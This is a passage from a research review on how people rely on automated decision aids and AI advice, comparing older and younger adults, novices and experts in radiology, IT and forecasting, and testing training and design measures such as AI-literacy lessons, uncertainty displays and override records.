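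Average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after the correct signals and fell to 4.04 after the errors. Older participants gave higher ratings throughout, averaging 5.17 compared with 4.29 among younger ones. This gap has a margin of error of about 0.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in trust did not differ significantly between the age groups (*p* = 0.19), but younger participants lowered their ratings of the signals' usefulness more.

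In this experiment, at least, older participants' higher trust was not simply a result of responding less to failure. Greater interest in technology probably does not explain it either, because the two age groups scored almost the same on a measure of that interest (4.23 and 4.22 out of 6). They also reported the same general tendency to trust automation, although answers to the questions about this were not very consistent with one another.

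| Aid | Average trust | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|
| Medication reminders | Higher among older adults | Older adults lowered their trust less |
| Advice about gauges | Lower among older adults when the aid was poor | Only older adults trusted the 60% aid less than the 80% one |
| Farm-vehicle alarm | Higher among older adults | Older adults' trust was no longer higher when the errors came late |
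| Diabetes app | No clear difference | Not reported |
| Self-driving car | No clear difference | Younger adults lowered their trust more |
| Pedestrian signals | Higher among older adults | No clear difference for trust, but younger adults' ratings of usefulness fell more |

Older adults therefore often report more trust on average, but their response to failure does not differ consistently from that of younger adults. They too can lose trust in an aid. In 2003, Honeywell, the technology company where Ho and colleagues worked, tested a monitoring system in eleven older people's homes. One woman took her medicine half an hour early, which was one minute too early for the system to count it, so it reminded her to take it again. The system was working as designed, but clients saw such reminders as errors, and at least one said she did not trust it.

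### Working memory and the effort of checking

The best evidence for the working-memory explanation comes from experiments that varied how busy people were. Ho and colleagues describe a flight simulation by Vincenzi and Mouloua in which participants had to track a target, manage fuel and monitor an automated system at the same time. Older adults missed more of the automation's failures than younger adults. In two similar experiments with only one or two tasks, there was no age difference. Ho and colleagues conclude that older adults become more reliant than younger ones only when workload is high.

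Memory could also explain why older participants in the medication experiment checked the system more but still followed its mistakes. Someone who forgets a reading has to look at it again, but this will not show her that the recommendation is wrong if she has also forgotten the correct dose. People may also need memory to learn how often a device fails. In an experiment by Sanford and Maule, one of three machines caused 60% of the faults. Younger adults learned to check that machine more often than the other two, but older adults did not.

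High workload does not always lead older adults to rely too much on an aid. In the farm-vehicle experiment, two tasks kept participants busy for an hour, yet older adults checked the alarms more than students did. In the luggage experiment, older adults seem to have used the aid's advice too little, which poor memory would not predict.

The results are easier to reconcile if memory matters mainly when people need it to check the advice. In the farm vehicle, participants could check an alarm by looking for a deer, which took them less than a second on average, and they got a message immediately if they made a mistake. In the diabetes experiment, the necessary information stayed on the screen, and older adults had four minutes for each question, twice as long as students. By contrast, people can catch a wrong dose only if they remember the right one. But the experiments differed in many other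 ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Few of the experiments measured memory. Hensch and colleagues suggest that poorer memory may explain why older pedestrians' ratings of usefulness fell less, but they did not test memory. Sanchez tested it by asking participants to repeat series of numbers backwards, and students did better than older adults. That alone does not show that memory affected reliance, because the groups also differed in other abilities. Comparing people of the same age whose memories differ would provide better evidence.

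### Small samples and a changing older generation

Several of these findings come from small samples. Sanchez had ten participants for each combination of age, type of error and timing. In the diabetes experiment, 30 people in each age group used the app. Older adults' reliance score was 0.08 points higher than students', with a margin of error of about 0.18. Older adults could therefore have relied on the app slightly less than students, or up to a quarter of a point more, which is about as large as the effect of the doctor's picture.

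The students and older adults in the diabetes experiment may also have differed in motivation. The students took part for extra credit in a psychology course, while the older adults had answered newspaper advertisements and received $7 an hour. Experiments that compare 20-year-olds with 70-year-olds also leave out the people in between, who gave a simulated chatbot's answers the highest accuracy ratings in Cohn and colleagues' survey experiment.

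The older participants in the early experiments also had much less experience with computers than people of the same age have now. Even in 2011, only 11% of Americans over 65 owned a smartphone, compared with 52% of those aged 18 to 29. Pak and colleagues told participants that the diabetes aid was an advanced smartphone app, but did not ask whether they had ever used one. Some of the older adults' trust may have come from the device being new to them.

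The experiments with self-driving cars and pedestrian signals are more recent, and their older participants were fairly comfortable with technology. These participants still lowered some of their ratings less than younger participants did, which suggests that unfamiliarity with computers does not fully explain the age difference. Neither experiment reported whether people relied on the technology when it was wrong, so the evidence that older adults follow more bad advice comes from much earlier studies than the evidence about their trust.

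Research on driver assistance also suggests that trust and reliance can differ. Biassoni and Gnerre reviewed 20 studies of drivers aged 60 and over in *Understanding Elderly Drivers' Perception of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2024). In a simulator study, older participants trusted automated driving more than people under 30 did. In research on automatic braking, however, more than half of the older drivers pressed the brake themselves after the system had begun to slow the car. Older drivers also tended to prefer systems that informed or warned them over systems that took control.

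It is uncertain how far these findings apply to chatbots, and Cohn and colleagues' experiment does not answer this question because their simulated chatbot made no mistakes. A person who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together has to check the answer against another source, and if they don't, they may never learn that it was wrong. If the effort of checking explains the earlier results, older adults are more likely to rely too much on a chatbot for questions like this than for ones they can easily check, such as the way to a familiar shop.

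## Studies comparing novices and experts at work

Experts can often check an aid's advice against their own knowledge, so they should catch more of its mistakes than novices do. But they may also be more likely to reject correct advice, because they trust their own judgement more.

Whether expertise improves decisions depends on how accurate the aid is. Imagine an expert whose over-reliance is 30 percentage points lower than a novice's but whose under-reliance is 10 points higher. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the expert gets 3 more answers right in every 100 by catching wrong advice (0.1 × 30) but loses 9 by rejecting right advice (0.9 × 10). If the aid is right only 60% of the time, the expert gains 12 and loses 6. The two effects balance when the aid is right 75% of the time. As the aid improves beyond that, an expert who keeps the same habits falls further behind the novice.

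### National-security professionals and forecasts

The best-known evidence that experts ignore advice comes from *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which compared 70 US national-security professionals with 301 online workers. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and forecast three events, then received advice and could change their answers. Everyone received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

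The professionals gave the advice less weight than the online workers did, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The online workers gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. The professionals' response looks more like confidence in their own judgement than a particular dislike of algorithms.

When the advice came from an algorithm, the online workers' forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals were less accurate because they ignored good advice. However, the advice was good for only some of the forecasts. The table shows the advice's error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2.

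| Event | Probability in the advice | Did it happen? | Error of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| A North American or EU government imposes sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| Britain formally begins to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

Answering 50% every time would have given an error of 0.5 on each forecast, which is better than the advice's average of 0.68. The sanctions came on 29 December 2016. If they had come a few days later, the advice about sanctions would have had an error of only 0.03. Three events are too few to show how much accuracy experts usually lose by discounting advice.

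The professionals were also older on average (46 compared with 39), and 67 of the 70 were men, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Participants who were more certain that they knew what an algorithm is took less advice, whether from an algorithm or from people.

Even people without special expertise are less likely to choose an algorithm over their own judgement than over someone else's. In another of the experiments, 403 people chose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, but when it was their own, only 66% did.

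### Right and wrong advice about X-rays

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

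Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from AI, but the label made no significant difference to how accurately they diagnosed. AI advice influenced them about as much as a colleague's did, so a survey of their opinions would have wrongly suggested that they resist it.

The published figures allow a rough calculation of how often each group went wrong.

| | Radiologists (%) | Other physicians (%) |
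|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice | 28 | 42 |
| Misdiagnosed one of the two | 44 | 41 |
| Diagnosed both correctly | 28 | 17 |
| Average share of misdiagnoses with wrong advice | 50 | 62 |
| Average share of misdiagnoses with right advice | 10 | 25 |

The radiologists did better than their less specialized colleagues with both kinds of advice and showed no sign of rejecting more of the right advice. They still misdiagnosed half of the cases in which the advice was wrong. Some of these errors might have happened without any advice, but the experiment had no unaided group, so we can't tell how many.

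Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who misdiagnosed both cases "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify such people. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would miss both errors and 25% would catch both by luck alone, close to the 28% observed in each group. This may be why years of experience and attitudes to AI did not predict who was susceptible.

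The radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice did not reappear in a follow-up with 222 physicians, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). All the advice in this study was correct, and radiologists rated it almost the same whether it was attributed to AI or a person. They were more confident in their diagnoses when they believed it came from AI. Marking the relevant area on the X-ray improved non-radiologists' accuracy by about 6 points. Radiologists gained about 3 points, which was not a significant improvement.

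### Experience with mammograms and brain scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists at three levels of experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is, while seeing suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

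| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct ratings when it was wrong (%) | Combined for 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 | 20 | 62 |
| Moderately experienced | 81 | 25 | 64 |
| Very experienced | 82 | 46 | 71 |

Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong. The last column combines the two published percentages and shows that the inexperienced radiologists would have given more correct ratings (70%) if they had accepted every suggestion. The very experienced ones did about as well as the system alone. If both groups responded the same way to a system that was right 95% of the time, 77% of the inexperienced group's ratings and 80% of the very experienced group's would be correct, so the gap would shrink from about 10 points to 4.

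The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated, so the percentages may not apply to products used in hospitals. Radiologists might become more wary of a real system that was wrong in 30% of cases.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small 2025 study, supports the finding that experience protects against wrong advice. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced ones. It stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so the study is weak evidence that very experienced readers are not swayed by wrong advice.

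The type of decision also matters. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, radiology residents categorized breast images and recommended what to do next. In 19% of the cases where they had chosen the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI. If the study had recorded only the category, these residents would have appeared to resist the bad advice.

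The experienced readers in these studies did not seem especially ready to reject correct advice, unlike Logg and colleagues' forecasters. One possible reason is that the forecasters gave their own answers before they saw the advice, while Gaube's physicians saw the advice together with the X-ray. People may be less willing to give up an answer they have already committed to. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, describe an earlier study that fits this explanation, in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

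### Whether experience predicts who gains from AI

The largest of these radiology experiments, reported in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), did not find that inexperienced radiologists gained more from AI overall. They could have gained more even if they followed more wrong advice, because inexperienced radiologists have more mistakes for an aid to correct. The researchers analysed the work of 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 conditions from chest X-rays, with and without AI. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the correct probability, so an estimate of 60% when the correct figure was 80% counted as an error of 20 points.

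AI reduced some radiologists' average error by up to 1.4 points and increased others' by up to 1.3. Without AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. The researchers also used a model combining all three to divide the radiologists into a group predicted to benefit more and a group predicted to benefit less. Error fell by 0.07 points in the first group and 0.09 in the second. These figures have margins of error of about 0.3, so a modest effect of experience or familiarity with AI is still possible.

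The AI's accuracy mattered much more. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the correct probability, but rose by 17 points when the estimate was more than 80 points off.

Yu and colleagues also show how a study can wrongly conclude that weaker performers gain most. For example, two equally skilled radiologists might both have an average error of 10 points. On one set of X-rays, by chance, the first has an error of 13 and the second an error of 7. They then read the same X-rays with an aid that has no effect, and their errors return to 10. The aid seems to have helped the "weak" radiologist by 3 points and harmed the "strong" one by 3.

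The researchers measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another, to avoid the mistake of using the same cases for both. Measured this way, skill did not significantly predict how much a radiologist benefited from AI. When they used the same cases for both, each additional point of error without AI seemed to add about 0.3 points of benefit.

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a 2025 review, compares readers by experience in 13 studies and still finds some evidence, in several of them, that less experienced readers gain more from AI. In one, AI helped readers with less than five years' experience detect lung nodules about as well as those with ten years or more. Grouping readers by years of experience avoids the problem of lucky and unlucky scores, but many of the groups contained only one reader, whose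 results are weak evidence about other people with the same experience.

The findings of Dratsch and Yu are compatible. Experienced radiologists may lose less when an aid is wrong but also gain less when it is right, because they would have found more of the problems themselves. The overall benefit could then be similar at every level of experience.

### Older clinicians' ratings of AI in breast-cancer care

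Most of these experiments compare participants by experience, not age. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports results for both. In the study, 28 US clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images with an aid that was about 81% accurate. They first rated how far they agreed that AI would play an important role in medicine and be useful in their own jobs.

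Participants aged 55 and over expected AI to play a larger role than those aged 25 to 34 did, and rated it more useful for their own work. Some clinicians interviewed by Rainey and colleagues expected the opposite of older colleagues. Older participants also reported less stress and mental effort after using the aid. Radiologists generally expected AI to play a large role, while male oncologists gave the lowest ratings for its expected role. Female oncologists considered AI the most useful for their own work.

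The sample is too small to support these comparisons, as it included only about five oncologists of either sex. The published significance tests also seem to overstate how certain the differences are. The test results fit a sample of about 112 answers, which suggests that Rezaeian and colleagues counted each person's rating four times, once for each version of the aid. With one rating per person, the *p*-values for AI's role would be roughly 0.11 for age and 0.17 for profession, so neither difference would be significant.

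The clinicians also gave their ratings before seeing any advice, and the researchers did not report whether older participants accepted more or less of it. The experiment therefore offers weak evidence that older clinicians are more positive about AI, and no evidence about whether they rely on it more.

### Experience and accountability in an IT department

Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, found that workers with moderate experience gained most from an aid. They studied 153 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. Each worker received eight requests for help, such as resetting a password or fixing a security problem. They were to solve four by hand and four with a tool that suggested which of 7,000 sets of instructions to use and could carry them out automatically. The two groups of requests were almost identical in most cases,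 so the researchers could compare each worker's results with and without the tool.

| Experience in IT | Change in requests solved when using the tool (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | −21 |
| More than 3 and up to 6 years | +16 |
| More than 6 and up to 9 years | +20 |
| More than 9 years | −5 (not significant) |

Overall, the tool made almost no difference. Workers solved 70% of requests with it and 68% by hand. As in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, a straight-line comparison would not have shown most of the pattern. More senior workers received harder requests, but the same curve appeared among middle-grade workers alone, who all drew their requests from the same pool.

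Both the least and the most experienced workers often rejected correct suggestions, apparently for different reasons. The least experienced tended to give up on requests that took their colleagues an average of nine minutes longer to solve. In interviews, they said they could not tell whether a suggestion was correct. The most experienced were just as likely to reject a suggestion on an easy request as on a hard one. Some worried that the tool might disrupt other systems and felt responsible for preventing this. One, with 12 years of experience, said, "We cannot go blindly before seeing anything and just execute the runbooks" (the sets of instructions).

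Unlike the beginners, the inexperienced radiologists followed most of the wrong advice they received. This may be because an IT worker who was unsure could leave a request for someone to solve by hand later, while a radiologist in an experiment had to give an answer, and the aid's answer was the easiest one available. Novices may therefore rely on an aid too much in one workplace and too little in another, even if they are equally uncertain in both.

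The IT workers were all between 23 and 35 years old, so old age or growing up without computers does not explain why the most experienced were reluctant. A field study of medical record coders also distinguished task experience from seniority. According to INFORMS's *New Research Unveils the Complex Nature of Human-AI Interactions* (2023), workers with more task experience gained more from AI, but senior workers gained less because they trusted it less, probably as a result of their broader responsibilities. A company that attributed this distrust to poor computer skills might send senior staff on a course when they needed a way to check what the tool would do.

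Experts can also become less willing to accept good advice. In a 2026 experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, participants made a series of personal-finance decisions with advice that was always sound, but never learned whether their decisions were right. Among those who received advice on every decision, people who considered themselves expert accepted less of it over time. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with their own opinion. The participants were not finance professionals, but the researchers cite a similar case from hospitals, where radiologists in two of three departments stopped taking AI into account because they found it too demanding to deal with.

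### What records of overrides can show

Many workplaces could measure reliance without an experiment, by recording how often staff override an aid. A low override rate could mean that the advice is good, that staff defer to it, or that they have no time to check it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites research in which people relied more on algorithms when they had to decide quickly.

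Consider two invented hospitals whose doctors each receive 1,000 yes/no recommendations and override 50 of them.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 35 | 40 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 15 | 10 |
| Overrides that were justified | 70% | 80% |
| Over-reliance | 5/40 = 12.5% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Wrong final decisions | 5 + 15 = 20 | 160 + 10 = 170 |

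Both hospitals have an override rate of 5%, but Hospital B makes more than eight times as many wrong decisions. Reviewing only the overrides would make Hospital B look better, because a larger share of its overrides is justified. Reviewers can see the difference in wrong decisions only if they also check the recommendations that doctors accepted.

Allen and Choudhury's study shows why outcome data are useful. The researchers knew the correct solution to every request, so they could sort the workers' responses to the tool's top suggestion by whether those responses were right.

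| | Followed (% of requests) | Rejected (% of requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion was right | 76.0 | 14.2 |
| Suggestion was wrong | 6.2 | 3.6 |

The workers overrode the top suggestion for 17.8% of requests, and only a fifth of those overrides were justified (3.6/17.8). They rejected 16% of the correct suggestions (under-reliance, 14.2/90.2) and accepted 63% of the incorrect ones (over-reliance, 6.2/9.8). They chose the right instructions for about 80% of requests, while accepting every top suggestion would have given 90%.

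Junior and senior staff may also override the aid at different rates because they handle different cases. If seniors handle the harder cases and the aid makes more mistakes on those, seniors should override it more often.

Eye-tracking can help researchers tell whether someone who accepted bad advice made a careful mistake or failed to look, which outcomes alone do not show. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The readers also spent less time looking at the cancers. Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents sometimes changed a rating because AI had drawn their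 attention to something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. An override record would not distinguish between these reasons.

In some jobs, people also disagree about what counts as a good outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research on staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use an algorithm to help decide which child welfare reports to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The staff's judgement narrowed this to 9%. A smaller gap may be a good reason to override the algorithm, but it does not show whether the staff were better than the algorithm at identifying children in danger.

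Outcomes can also be slow to appear or depend on the decision itself. An investment may take years to succeed or fail, and if a doctor treats a patient on an aid's advice, nobody sees what would have happened without the treatment. Hospitals could partly avoid this problem by having independent specialists judge a random sample of cases, including some where the doctor accepted the advice, without seeing the aid's recommendation.

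## Tests of training and design meant to improve reliance

A hospital or company whose staff accept too much bad advice from a decision aid can train them or change how the aid presents its advice. If low proficiency causes poor reliance, training should reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. Surveys can't test this, because people with AI training may have trusted AI more even before they took a course. Trials are more informative, especially when researchers assign the training at random, but their results so far conflict.

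### Short lessons about AI

Chiang and Yin's *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022) was an early study of whether lessons about machine learning change how laypeople use a model's advice. The year before, they had found that over-reliance fell when a short text warned people that a model does worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. Morrill and Noetel (2023) reported that a five-minute text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Reminders to verify a chatbot's answers, one of the measures tested in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), also reduced both.

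Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, got a worse result. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 or 19 to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a version that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The second text took about three and a half minutes longer to read. The pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were right and half were wrong.

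| | Brief introduction (%) | AI-literacy text (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 56 | 49 | −7 (not significant) |
| Under-reliance | 19 | 37 | +18 |

The trial was too small to show that such lessons leave over-reliance unchanged. The 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the text could have cut over-reliance by as much as 27 points or raised it by as much as 13. The rise in under-reliance is statistically significant, but its size is also uncertain.

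If both differences were real, the lesson would make pupils less accurate with almost any useful aid. Suppose the decisions are yes/no choices and the aid is right 90% of the time. In every 100 decisions, the trained pupils would lose about 16 correct answers by rejecting good advice and gain less than one by rejecting bad advice. The lesson would increase their correct answers only if the aid was right less than 29% of the time.

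Rejecting bad advice did not help the pupils much either. They rejected wrong recommendations 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times. Overall they solved 43% of the puzzles, while accepting every recommendation would have given 50%. Puppart and Aru removed ChatGPT's answer from the options after a pupil rejected it, so a pupil who rejected a right recommendation could no longer solve the puzzle.

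Pupils who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works, but not about its limits, which they may have known already. Pupils can also know that chatbots make mistakes without being able to tell which answer is wrong. In one puzzle, ChatGPT's working gave an object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still accepted its conclusion. Pupils who thought longer about wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but those who thought longer about right recommendations also rejected more of them.

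### Practice in questioning a chatbot

Longer training with practice has had somewhat better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned why chatbots give wrong or incomplete answers, then practised judging prompts and responses. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

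| | No workshop (%) | Workshop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 79 | 74 |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 67 | 52 |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 28 | 59 |

The workshop group accepted poor prompts, which resembles over-reliance, 15 points less often. They also rejected good prompts, which resembles under-reliance, 5 points more often, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The two differences were not significantly different in size, so the workshop may have just made pupils more reluctant to accept any prompt. The follow-up questions are better evidence that the pupils learned something useful, and their final answers were also modestly better.

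The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed before the workshop. Another 27 pupils attended it but missed the test. Clerc and colleagues also found that questionnaires about AI and the pupils' thinking habits did not reliably predict their behaviour, so a teacher could not have used them to identify who needed the workshop.

### Trained physicians and faulty advice

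Even a much longer course did not fully protect doctors against bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. A randomly chosen half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

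Physicians who received error-free recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations included errors. The two groups' diagnostic reasoning scores also differed by 14 points after adjustment, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

The published averages combine results for good and bad advice, but they allow a rough estimate for each. If the group given some erroneous advice did as well as the other group on its three unaltered cases, it got only about 62% of the altered ones right (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). Over-reliance would then be at most about 38%, and under-reliance at most about 10%. Both could be lower, because some wrong diagnoses may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT, which only about 70% of the participants consulted, according to NEJM Clinician.

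The trial does not show whether the course led doctors to follow fewer of the errors, because it had no untrained group. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), required every doctor to complete the training first.

In a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, participants probably had the opposite problem and made too little use of a language model's advice. All 58 physicians who completed the trial had AI training, but only some could consult the model. Those with access scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Training that only made doctors more suspicious might have helped in the trial with deliberate errors but done harm in this one.

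### Confidence in work done with AI

People are less likely to check an answer if they are sure it is right. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, examined whether people who know more about AI judge their AI-assisted work more accurately. They had 246 Americans solve 20 logic problems from a law-school admission test with ChatGPT. Participants averaged 13.0 correct answers but thought they had 16.5.

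Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores more (a correlation of 0.21). A person one standard deviation above average in technical understanding overestimated by about 0.8 more questions than an average person. Technical understanding was almost unrelated to actual scores. It also didn't help people tell which of their answers were right, measured by whether they were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

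Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the experiment did not teach anyone about AI. Participants also rated their own AI literacy in the questionnaire, and people who overrate their knowledge may overrate their test performance too.

It is also uncertain whether AI caused the overestimates. Aalto University, the lead researchers' institution, titled its summary *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which implies that it did. In the first experiment, people with AI overestimated more than an earlier sample who had taken the test without it. But in a second experiment, where Fernandes and colleagues promised extra pay for accurate estimates, people without AI overestimated by just as much as people with it.

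| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number correct (of 20) | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Prompting people to reflect may change how they use AI without improving their self-knowledge. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 participants, found that giving people feedback about their own thinking reduced how much work they left to an AI assistant. But the feedback did not significantly change how accurately they predicted their scores on a later six-question test. Participants underestimated their scores on average, so overconfidence is not universal.

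### Feedback on the aid's errors

People who get no feedback on an aid's performance may judge it by how often it agrees with them, particularly on tasks where they feel confident. Lu and Yin found this in three randomized experiments, reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*.

Judging an aid by how often it agrees with them could lead less skilled people to distrust a good one. Imagine an aid that answers 90% of yes/no questions correctly and whose errors are unrelated to its users' errors. An expert who is also right 90% of the time will agree with it on 82% of questions, but a novice who is right 60% of the time will agree with it on only 58%. If the novice is as confident as the expert, the aid will look much worse to the novice.

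Practice cases with known answers would show a novice whether they or the aid was wrong. Experiments described by the Inclusive Design Research Centre found that people's trust in a model depends on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe, so organisations can use practice as well as published figures to influence trust. However, the aid may make no errors in a short practice session. If it is right 95% of the time, 20 randomly chosen cases will include no mistakes about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A trainer could add mistakes to show where the aid fails, but would then have to tell users how rare mistakes are in normal use, or they might reject good advice.

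Practice is also less useful if real cases differ from the practice ones. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) warn that a model's accuracy on one dataset can be misleading when the model is used on a different kind of data. They propose that users practice debugging the system by looking for its faults, so that users can judge individual recommendations and not only average accuracy.

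In the conference abstract *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, Kilburn and Jackson (2025) report that people with prior experience trusted a decision aid less, and that letting users customize it made no difference. The abstract does not report whether the aid deserved more trust, so the lower trust may have been good judgement.

### Displays of uncertainty

An aid can also help users by showing its confidence in each recommendation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested how much this helps when the aid's confidence is informative. Each of 110 participants used one of five simulated aids. Four were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In the table, 50% means the aid's confidence did not separate them better than chance.

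| Aid's accuracy (%) | Chance that the aid is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one (%) | Participants' accuracy after advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 50 | 67 |
| 66 | 76 | 69 |
| 66 | 89 | 73 |
| 66 | 99 | 78 |
| 55 | 99 | 78 |

Before seeing advice, participants were right about 55% of the time. Those who used the fourth aid reached 78%. Accepting all its advice would have given only 66%, so they must have been able to tell much of the good advice from the bad. Users of the fifth aid did just as well, although that aid was right only 55% of the time. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, and few real aids are likely to signal their own errors this reliably. Still, making an aid's confidence more informative may sometimes help users more than making the aid more accurate.

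In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 online participants monitored a system that sorted images. They did better when the system's confidence matched its accuracy than when it was highly confident regardless of its accuracy. They also became more willing to rely on the better-calibrated system over time.

Hedged wording can have a similar effect. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which people followed fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording. Explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, but sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. Readers can check a source, but a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may only make it more convincing.

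Showing users the uncertainty in an estimate can raise their trust. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that recommended working hours to 51 gig drivers, who deliver food or carry passengers for companies such as Uber. Some versions gave a single estimate of the driver's earnings, and others gave a range from a bad week to a good one. Ranges raised trust, although the researchers had expected them to lower it by making errors more visible. More cautious wording and more detailed estimates made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. This greater willingness is an improvement only if the recommended schedules were good, which these results do not show.

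### Making users think before they accept

Some designs are meant to stop people from accepting advice automatically, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see the aid's. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that these steps reduced over-reliance, but that users rated them less useful than designs that let them act quickly.

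Committing to an answer first could also increase under-reliance, as it may have done among Logg and colleagues' national-security professionals. An organisation that tests this design should therefore count both over-reliance and under-reliance. The extra effort may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for choosing a restaurant.

Requiring users to approve a system's work doesn't guarantee that they check it carefully. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested a system they had built to help researchers find and summarize published studies. Users must approve the search strategy, select the papers and validate the final report, but a single click can be enough to confirm a step. After about 15 minutes with the system, 22 of 63 participants (35%) said they had high or very high trust in its summaries and reports without further human checking, while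 19 had low trust and 22 were neutral.

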